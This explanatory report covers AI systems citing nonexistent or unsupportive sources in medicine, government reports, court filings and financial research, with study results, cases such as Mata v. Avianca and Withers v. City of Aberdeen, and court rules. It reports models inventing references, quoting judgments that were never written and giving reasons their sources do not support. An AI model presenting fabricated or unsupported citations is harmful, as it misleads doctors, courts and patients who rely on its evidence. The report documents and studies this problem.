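Three doctors judged 284 of these claim-citation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the majority verdict of three doctors is more consistent than one doctor's judgment. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81%, 85% and 88% of the time, about as often as another doctor would. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, all from answers by the one model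 with web search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

That model was GPT-4 with search. In the preprint, 99% of its links worked, its sources supported 69% of its statements, and 54% of its answers were fully supported. Without search, 69% of GPT-4's links worked, its sources supported 42% of its statements, and 23% of its answers were fully supported, compared with only 8% for Gemini Pro.

The 54% figure reflects both answers with no sources and answers whose sources didn't fully support them. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. Among the answers that did have sources, at least 68% were fully supported (54.3 ÷ 0.8). A reader can see at once that an answer has no sources, but has to open the links to check whether the sources it cites fully support it.

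Results also depended on where the question came from. GPT-4 with search cited sources that fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. It cited the Mayo Clinic more than any other site, so it may often have found the page that the question came from, whereas a question on a forum seldom has a single page that answers it.

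Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an account by members of the team, gives two examples of GPT-4 citing sources that did not support its answers. GPT-4 stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited had found the opposite. It also recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. That advice was probably right, since American resuscitation guidelines have long given 360 joules for monophasic machines. But the cited source covered only biphasic machines, in which the current runs both ways, so a doctor could not have used it to check the advice.

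### What newer models get wrong

*Verifiable by Construction*, the September 2026 study that asked models for exact quotations, tested 14 models on 222 questions. The researchers gave each model relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. An LLM judge then read the question, each claim and its quotations, but not the guidelines, and decided whether the quotations supported every point. These are the results for seven of the models:

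| | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| **Kimi K3** | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
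| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. Across all 14 models, about 7,000 claims had an exact quotation, and the judge found that the quotation contradicted only two of them.

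For the last column, the judge searched the guideline sections again for the missing evidence. It found enough to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 37% to 85%, so the model had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. The test was close to a best case, because a language model wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI on a harder task, answering biomedical research questions that nobody has settled. Nearly all the citations led to real works. An LLM judge checked 4,649 of these and found that about 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% didn't support it. A second judge found that 11% didn't support it. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some support in the full papers.

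These figures don't show that models have become worse since SourceCheckup, because the 2026 guideline test used a stricter standard. SourceCheckup passed a statement if a web page as a whole supported it, while the guideline test required a short quotation to cover every detail. The newer studies do show that nonexistent sources are now a less common reason for citations to fail, and sources that cover only part of the claim are a more common one.

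### Right answers with the wrong evidence

An AI system can also reach the correct conclusion but give a reason that its source doesn't support. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in one of the most laborious parts of medical research. The team works at the US National Library of Medicine and the library of the National Institutes of Health.

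Before researchers combine the results of several trials, they judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design or reporting is to have distorted the result. A standard checklist, RoB 2, covers how the trial assigned people to treatments, whether it departed from the plan, whether data are missing, how it measured outcomes, and whether it reported results selectively. Liang and colleagues took 97 trials from a 2023 review of mental health programmes by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Human reviewers had already assessed all of them. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 received the text of each trial report, answered the checklist and gave a short reason for each answer.

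The software then looked for evidence behind each reason:

1. It cut the trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters.
2. It ranked the passages by how many words they shared with the question, the answer and the reason, giving more weight to rarer words.
3. It passed the top five to GPT-5, which acted as the judge.
4. The judge labelled the reason as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the passage it relied on.

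Liang and colleagues report that the models were 90–98% accurate, counting an answer as correct if it pointed in the same direction as the human reviewers' answer. Their detailed results are lower, at 78–83%, in two of the five areas, missing data and outcome measurement. The judge found support for only 60–65% of the models' reasons. GPT-5's overall verdict pointed in the same direction as the humans' on every trial, but about 37% of its reasons for those verdicts lacked support.

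GPT-5 answered 89.5% of all questions correctly and gave supported reasons for 65.5%. Even if every supported reason came with a correct answer, at least 24% of its answers (89.5 − 65.5) were correct but had unsupported reasons, which is over a quarter of its correct answers.

The models were probably using the trial reports rather than guessing, and some of the missing evidence was probably in the reports too. Most published trials assign people to treatments properly, so a model that always answered "yes" when asked about this would usually be right. Comparing its answers with those of human reviewers would reveal the problem only when a badly run trial came along. But on the questions about assignment, the models got at least 95% right both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no", which a model that relied on what is usual could not do.

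The limit of five passages makes this more likely. Together they hold at most 7,000 characters, a little over a thousand words, while trial reports usually run to several thousand words. "Not found" means that the evidence wasn't in those five passages. Matching by words can also miss a passage that makes the same point in different terms. Support rose substantially when the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three to five. They did not test more than five, so nobody knows where the rise would stop.

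Some reasons may be impossible to support this way, because RoB 2 allows the answer "no information" and no short passage can show that a report never mentions something. GPT-5 also judged its own reasons as well as the other models', and may have been too lenient with its own, which would make the 60–65% too high. That figure is best read as the share of reasons that a quick automated search can confirm. If GPT-5's approvals are sound, the share of reasons that the reports support is at least that high.

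Each trial took 50 to 158 seconds to process. Liang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could use the method to decide which reasons to check by hand. Other researchers need the reasons to challenge a judgment, and someone who reads only a correct verdict can't correct a wrong reason behind it.

### The US children's health report

On 22 May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on the causes of chronic illness in children. It cited more than 500 sources. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of them didn't seem to exist.

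The reporters, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto, searched for the papers and contacted the people named as authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the commission credited to her. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, also describes real studies that the commission misread. One study supposedly about children's sleep had tested college students.

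Other newspapers then found two more non-existent papers and 21 dead links (Dyer, 2025, *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*). Many links contained the tag "oaicite", which ChatGPT can leave in text that people copy from it. The tag is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to gather sources, but not that ChatGPT invented the non-existent papers. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI.

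Officials replaced all seven sources within a day and had changed at least 18 citations by early June. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, compared the wording before and after, and NOTUS asked researchers about the new citations. Five of the changes show how differently the corrections turned out:

| Original claim | Original source | After correction |
|---|---|---|
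| **20–25% of adolescents report anxiety symptoms and 15–20% report depressive symptoms** | A paper that doesn't exist | A real report, which gives 21% and 17% |
| **Drug advertising leads parents to make inappropriate requests for antidepressants** | A paper that doesn't exist | A weaker claim about advertising, with a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| **Doctors overprescribe drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases** | A paper that doesn't exist | No figures, and a real study of one insurance programme in Texas |
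| **Therapy works better than medication for children's mental health** | A review that didn't study therapy | An overview of research on adults |
| **School recess has declined since the 1970s** | A reference with the wrong title, journal and year | The correct reference, to a study of classroom behaviour |

The figures in the first row were about right, although the source was fictional. The officials withdrew the numbers in the asthma row. The last two rows still have citations that don't support the claim. Pim Cuijpers, who wrote the overview of adult research, told NOTUS that the overview can't be used for adolescents and that the commission had left out the overview's finding that therapy and medication work best together.

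So the corrections partly replaced one failure with another that is harder to see. Anyone could search for the original asthma paper's title and find that it didn't exist. To see the problem with its replacement, a reader has to know that one Texas programme between 2011 and 2015 is weak evidence about the whole country, as the study's author, Harold Farber, pointed out.

Officials at first marked their changes in the document, as scientific journals do, but then stopped. A health department spokesman said the substance of the report was the same, which is roughly true of the anxiety figures but not of the asthma figures. The report mainly assessed causes, and the commission's strategy was not due until August, so the corrections didn't directly test any policy.

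### The Newfoundland workforce plan

Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a ten-year healthcare staffing plan. The consultants forecast the need for workers in 21 occupations and made over 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

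In November 2025, six months after the government published the plan, the local news outlet The Independent found that it cited at least four papers that did not exist or appeared not to. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes three of the citations in detail. One was used to support a claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom Deloitte named as a co-author of the cited paper, said her team had never studied cost-effectiveness and never had the financial data to do so. Another was used to support a claim that recruiting locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. The third, on stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic, linked to a real article on a different subject.

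Deloitte said it had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations and had not used it to write the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. The province's health department also stood by the plan. In 2026 it told Ricochet and The Independent that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect.

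That defence applies to only part of the plan. A forecast can show how many nurses the province will need, but not whether bonuses or local recruitment are the cheapest way to get them. Two of the false citations were for claims about this second question. The claims may still be true, and Deloitte may have had other grounds for them, but the cited papers don't support them.

If Deloitte's staff used AI only to find citations, as the firm says, they may have written the claims first and looked for evidence afterwards. In that case, correcting the citations wouldn't change the findings, because the findings never depended on them. Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, similarly argued that research should begin with the literature.

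The regulator opened an investigation and dropped it in May 2026 without considering whether Deloitte had done anything wrong. The regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a separate consulting company that isn't registered with it. Neither Deloitte nor the department has announced a change to any recommendation.

### How a false reference could reach a patient

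An invented trial is unlikely to get into the main calculations behind a clinical guideline, because reviewers search databases for trials and take the results from the full reports, which an invented trial doesn't have. Background material is more vulnerable, since reviews often include "contextual questions", such as how common a condition is, that reviewers answer without a full systematic search. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* tested four AI systems on such questions. Their answers sounded plausible, but three of the four supplied no citations even when asked, and evaluating and fact-checking the answers took 10 to 60 minutes per review.

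A wrong reason could do more damage than an invented reference. Guideline panels give less weight to trials with a high risk of bias. If a model rates a flawed trial as sound and nobody checks why, the panel may recommend a treatment more strongly than the evidence justifies. Each later step would then cite a real document, so checking that the references exist would not catch the error. The Lancet audit also means reviewers can no longer assume that a reference in a published medical paper is real.

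In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the US and the Netherlands said they checked AI answers by rereading them, asking further questions or relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling. Some looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. An experienced doctor will catch many errors this way, but may miss one that looks plausible, such as the wrong starting week for aspirin.

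Patients have less information for judging citations. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that invented references can mislead patients who try to verify what they have read. A source that exists and supports the claim may still not fit the user's situation, for example because it studied a different population, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends checking for this too. Advice with good references can still be unsafe, as the safety flags against OpenEvidence showed.

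None of this research or reporting documents a patient harmed by a false AI citation. Such harm is plausible, and researchers have observed several of the steps that could lead to it. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no patient has been harmed, because a hospital that investigates a wrong dose will record the drug and the amount but may never learn that a doctor had read a chatbot's answer, let alone which source the chatbot cited. In the two policy cases, any effect would be spread across a population and would be even harder to trace.

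### What the rules require

Medical journals make authors responsible for checking citations. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, extended this to AI in 2023. Authors must disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for what it produces and make sure that quoted material has full citations. The committee had already told authors to verify references against the original papers or a database such as PubMed, and to check that they aren't citing retracted work. These recommendations cover the existence and status checks, but they don't require authors to record that they compared each claim with its source. The committee acknowledges that only some journals check every reference themselves.

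Cochrane's rules come closer to a support check. Its reviewers must justify each risk-of-bias judgment in writing, and normally two of them assess each trial independently. In a 2025 joint statement, Cochrane and three other organisations that review evidence added that people remain responsible for any review that uses AI and should oversee the work. They also said reviewers should report when they use AI to make or suggest a judgment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, likewise expects companies that submit evidence to it to declare their use of AI and to use it to assist people, not replace them.

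Under US law, some programs that advise health professionals are exempt from regulation as medical devices, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This condition requires developers to make checking possible, but it doesn't require a doctor with ten minutes per patient to check.

In response to the Deloitte affair, Newfoundland's government promised "strict review, human verification, and transparent quality controls" for its own use of AI, CTV News reported. It has since changed its policy on how suppliers disclose AI use. Disclosure would tell officials which reports need closer checking, but someone still has to open the sources. Deloitte said it was "fully responsible" for the accuracy of its citations, but it was a reporter who contacted two of the supposed authors and learned they had never written the papers.

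## What happens in law, and what do courts require?

A false citation is more likely to be discovered in a court case than in a government report. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier judgments, some of which the court has to follow. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look those judgments up, and so does the judge, who may have to rely on them. If a cited case does not exist, the judge often says so in a published decision, so law has an unusually full public record of these errors.

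The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented judgment.

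Castel's ruling briefly spread the error further. He attached a copy of one invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases American lawyers search, both added the full text, with links to other invented cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, as an example of the danger.

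### How many cases have courts found?

Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case qualifies if the court discussed the use of AI in more than passing and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes, as exceptions, some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The list covers false quotations and misdescribed judgments as well as invented cases, and many entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

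The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Most of the cases involving lawyers have no record of which AI system the lawyer used. Of the 117 that do, about half list ChatGPT and 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

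In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 American cases from the same database, up to October 2025. Half were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices also make up much of the American profession, so this doesn't establish that their lawyers make the mistake more often.

In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions for phrases that judges use when they can't find a case. Between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of these decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. People representing themselves had submitted the false cases in 78% of the 111 decisions.

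The figure of 211 is a minimum, because 54 of the decisions mention false cases without identifying them. If all 211 come from the other 57 decisions, those decisions average nearly four each, and the same average across all 111 would give about 410. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the count is based on public decisions that anyone can look up.

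A British barrister's collection of UK cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classes 64% of them as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Some entries are suspected or disputed, so a case's inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI.

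### When both sides cite cases that don't exist

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* began as a dispute over legal fees between a lawyer and a city in Mississippi. In November 2025 the city asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Its filings on that request and on another matter cited four cases that the court couldn't find, and the brief opposing the request cited two more. Judge Sharion Aycock raised the problem on her own initiative, and all four lawyers said they first learned from her order that their own filings cited false cases.

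A June 2026 sanctions order from the Northern District of Mississippi, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, explains how this happened. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who did the drafting and a local lawyer who also signed. The representative of the lawyer suing the city used a program called First Drafts to write the brief and didn't check the cases it cited. The city's lead lawyer used a research tool that, by her first account, wasn't built to cover Mississippi. Her firm required lawyers to verify the tool's output, and she had attended training on AI that year.

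Neither local lawyer knew that AI had been used, but neither had checked the citations. One had discussed drafts with her colleague without looking at the cases. The other had let his colleague add his signature to documents he hadn't read. Nobody had checked the brief, although its two signatures might have suggested that two people had.

The city's lead lawyer said her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were invented. Aycock called this irrelevant. She quoted an Alabama judge who had described the same defence as "a stroke of pure luck" and warned that leniency for being right would encourage lawyers to skip checking whenever they felt sure of the answer. Even when a lawyer states the law correctly, the judge still has to find the authority for it if the cited case is invented.

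Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the two drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She had already cancelled the trial planned for March 2026. The clients, who had written none of the filings, had 60 days to find new lawyers.

### When the cases are real

The second 2026 case shows why looking up case names is not enough. John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case and appealed against the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw, which produced a first draft of the appeal. Farris's court-appointed lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill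 Results".

Every authority in the three citations they questioned was genuine, but all three contained invented quotations. Two also misrepresented what the court had decided:

| | What the brief claimed | What the court had decided |
|---|---|---|
| **United States v. Washington** | The court reversed a longer sentence on similar facts | The court upheld the longer sentence |
| **United States v. Anthony** | The court reversed because the defendant had not directed anyone | The court reversed over how to count participants, and the defendant had admitted directing others |

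Both cases would have passed a check that they exist. For *Washington*, the brief gave the opposite of the actual result, which a lawyer could have seen by opening the judgment. The error with *Anthony* is harder to catch, because the court did reverse the longer sentence, as the brief claimed. A reader has to follow the court's reasoning to discover that the case doesn't help Farris.

The judges removed the lawyer, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They acknowledged that he had admitted the errors promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

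The Sixth Circuit cited the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* as evidence that lawyers can't assume legal products are safe. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and three commercial tools that search real legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted both false statements of law and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. The brief's use of *Washington* would count as both, since it misreports the decision and the source contradicts it.

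The commercial tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library notes. If a lawyer built a brief from ten answers, each with an independent 17% chance of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one hallucinated answer would be 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰). But some of the questions contained a deliberate false premise to test whether the tool would accept it, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The rates are also for 2024 products, and newer ones may well do better.

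Charlotin has compared legal tech vendors' past and present marketing. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises the finding that most vendors overstated how well their tools avoided hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

### False citations in judges' own orders

Judges and their staff can make the same mistake. Two American judges published faulty rulings in 2025 that contained AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticised both. Charlotin also lists an Indian case from January 2026, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a judge had relied on four fabricated cases.

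An error can also pass from a lawyer to a judge. In many American courts, the winning side drafts an order for the judge to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order that relied on two non-existent cases. One party's lawyer had apparently drafted the order.

If a brief contains a false citation, the court can reject the argument that relies on it. If a court order contains one, the parties must still obey the order unless a court changes it, and a person without a lawyer may not know how to challenge it. Other lawyers may also cite the order as genuine authority, and their citation would pass an existence check because the order exists, as would a citation to EY's report on loyalty fraud.

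### What do the rules require?

The main American rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is older than generative AI. Anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing the law. The signer must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

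Judges ask what a reasonable person would have checked before signing the filing, so an honest belief that the cited cases were real is no defence. Because the argument must rest on existing law, the signer must also check whether a later court has overruled any of those cases.

Courts can separately punish abuse of their procedures, but usually only if they find bad faith. In *Withers*, Aycock found bad faith in the two lawyers who had used AI without checking it, but only carelessness in the two who had signed. One of the drafters said she hadn't known AI could invent cases. Aycock didn't believe her, and quoted *Fletcher v. Experian*, a February 2026 decision in which the Fifth Circuit held that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

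The American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organisation in the country, gave more specific guidance in July 2024. Its Formal Opinion 512 makes managing lawyers responsible for setting clear policies on AI, Vaquill reports. The opinion also says that how much checking a lawyer needs to do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The Sixth Circuit left less room for judgment in *Farris*, where it told lawyers to check the accuracy of every citation and verify the propositions, whatever tool they use.

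An AI policy doesn't prevent errors if people don't follow it. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed a letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) apologising to the bankruptcy judge for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier. The motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, and the opposing law firm had pointed out the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Sullivan & Cromwell had rules and training on AI, but its standard review missed the errors, as Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports.

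Some courts now ask for an explicit statement about citations. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must include a statement verifying that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. The second requirement is less clear than the first, because a lawyer could read "accurately cited" as covering only the name, volume and page number. On that reading, a brief could comply while citing a case for the opposite of what the court decided.

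Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose their use of generative AI. Macintosh Zheng objects that disclosure doesn't show whether the cases are real, and that people who don't know AI can invent cases will sign a certificate in good faith. This objection is strong for people without a lawyer but weaker for lawyers, who can't plausibly claim they didn't know. A certificate also removes any doubt about who was supposed to check.

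A court can instead ask for the judgments themselves. According to Charlotin, a federal judge in Montana ordered a self-represented man in January 2026 to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. Someone who has to obtain a copy of a case will usually discover if it doesn't exist. But ChatGPT can write the copy too, as *Mata* shows. In *Farris* the court avoided this problem by requiring copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis.

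In England the leading decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025. The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure this happens. It also warned that penalties could range from a public rebuke to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, a referral to the police.

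Lawyers may also have to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal reports that American judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to point out the other side's false cases. In at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or grant relief to lawyers who hadn't reported the errors. This gives each side a reason to check the other's citations, but it also shifts some of the burden of a mistake to people who didn't make it.

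### What happens to people who are caught?

Most penalties are much smaller than those in the headlines. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (27%), and the median was $3,000. Some of those sums are awards of legal fees, not fines. Professional sanctions such as suspension appear in 116 of the 587 entries (20%).

A run of 50 entries in Charlotin's database, dated 13 to 26 January 2026, gives a sense of what usually happens. Thirty involved people representing themselves, and 21 of those ended with just a warning or no recorded penalty. Eighteen involved lawyers, two of whom had to pay money. Others had to take a course, tell their client about the errors or explain themselves to the court.

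The more serious cases often turn on what lawyers did after someone questioned the citations:

| | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Fletcher v. Experian** (2026) | Filed fabricated authorities and were not forthcoming about it | $2,500 |
| **Lnu v. Blanche** (2026) | Cited non-existent cases and later called the errors typos | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
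| **People v. Crabill** (2023) | Noticed the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| **Couvrette v. Wisnovsky** (2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that they had supported | $110,204 |

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that an early admission might have led to a lighter penalty. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found the same pattern. The starting point for the penalty is the seriousness of the error, and delay, concealment or blaming others can make the penalty much worse.

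A court can penalize a lawyer for false citations even when the overall accuracy rate would look good in a test of AI research tools. In a New York appeal called *LeTennier*, a lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the false ones, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Many of the false citations came after the lawyer had learned of the problem.

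Courts also treat similar conduct differently. Aycock disqualified and fined the two local lawyers in Mississippi who had signed without checking. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Most judges on a Seventh Circuit panel responded to a brief full of errors with a reminder to take care, though one colleague wanted a penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* calls this "astonishing tolerance".

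Ending a case punishes a lawyer severely for false citations, but the client can also lose a claim or defence that had nothing to do with the citations. A New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

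After two years of steep growth, the number of cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall probably comes from delays in finding decisions. Those four figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database held 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law, which means about 230 older decisions were added later, an increase of about a third. The third quarter would match the first quarter's present total with 86 late additions, an increase of 23%. The first quarter's total may grow too, but there have been six more months to find its decisions. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Law that keeping up with the list was starting to feel like too much, so he might be finding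 fewer cases.

If many more people are using AI in court, even a flat count of cases would be an improvement, because the rate per filing that involves AI would have fallen. Some evidence suggests that AI use is growing. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites figures from the law firm Fisher Phillips showing that employment lawsuits by people without a lawyer rose by 49% in 2025. Nobody has measured the rate per filing, because most people don't disclose that they used AI.

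A lower rate wouldn't prove that penalties work, since models improved over the same period. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves helps a little, because judges punish lawyers more heavily. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges, for example, have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers. If penalties had a strong effect, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of new cases.

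Lawyers' share of the cases has hardly changed. In Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025, 114 American cases involved lawyers and 160 involved people without one, which puts lawyers' share at 42%. They accounted for about 39% of the cases added over the following year. This suggests that penalties have had little effect so far, but the evidence is weak because the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds, and judges may write about lawyers' mistakes more often.

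Individual cases also suggest that being caught doesn't always change a lawyer's habits. One of the two drafters in *Withers* apologised to Aycock in January 2026. Two months later, she filed two documents containing non-existent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock hadn't yet fined her, so this shows that a hearing and a public apology didn't stop her, but not whether a fine would have. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in the database, including one with four in 30 days. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes an English case, reported by the Guardian in 2026, long after *Ayinde*, in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies.

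Deterrence works best on people who know they are breaking a rule. Most of these lawyers seem not to have known that the cases they cited were false, but they knew, or should have known, that they hadn't checked. A penalty therefore has to make lawyers check every brief, including the many in which they would find nothing wrong. A $3,000 fine is a modest incentive if the chance of getting caught seems small. Suspension, or a published judgment naming the lawyer, is probably a stronger one.

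Punishing people who don't have a lawyer is even less likely to prevent errors. Many can't afford legal help or a subscription to a legal database, and may not know that AI invents cases. A warning on court forms, with a link to a free database of judgments, might prevent more errors than a fine.

Errors like those in *Farris* could also continue even if lawyers cite fewer invented cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law. Catching the error requires reading the judgment, and busy courts may miss many of them. If lawyers respond to penalties by checking only that their cases exist, the official counts will fall faster than the actual number of errors in briefs.

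## What happens in financial and business analysis?

Financial analysis has no one like the opposing lawyer who looks up every citation. An investor who spots an error in a report on a company can profit by trading against the people who believe it, and has no reason to tell them. Much of the analysis is also private. The best evidence comes from one detailed test of AI-written investment reports and a series of faulty papers by large consulting firms, most of which the firms published themselves.

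### A test on 25 companies

Analysts at banks and research firms write equity research reports, which forecast a listed company's results, estimate what its shares are worth, and recommend buying, holding or selling them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deep research agents could do this work. The team, at the bank JPMorganChase, collected 100 professional reports from two research providers, which it calls Firm A and Firm B. The reports covered 25 large American companies in technology, finance and healthcare. Four agents then wrote their own versions, following each firm's structure and using only information available when the professional report came out. All four agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

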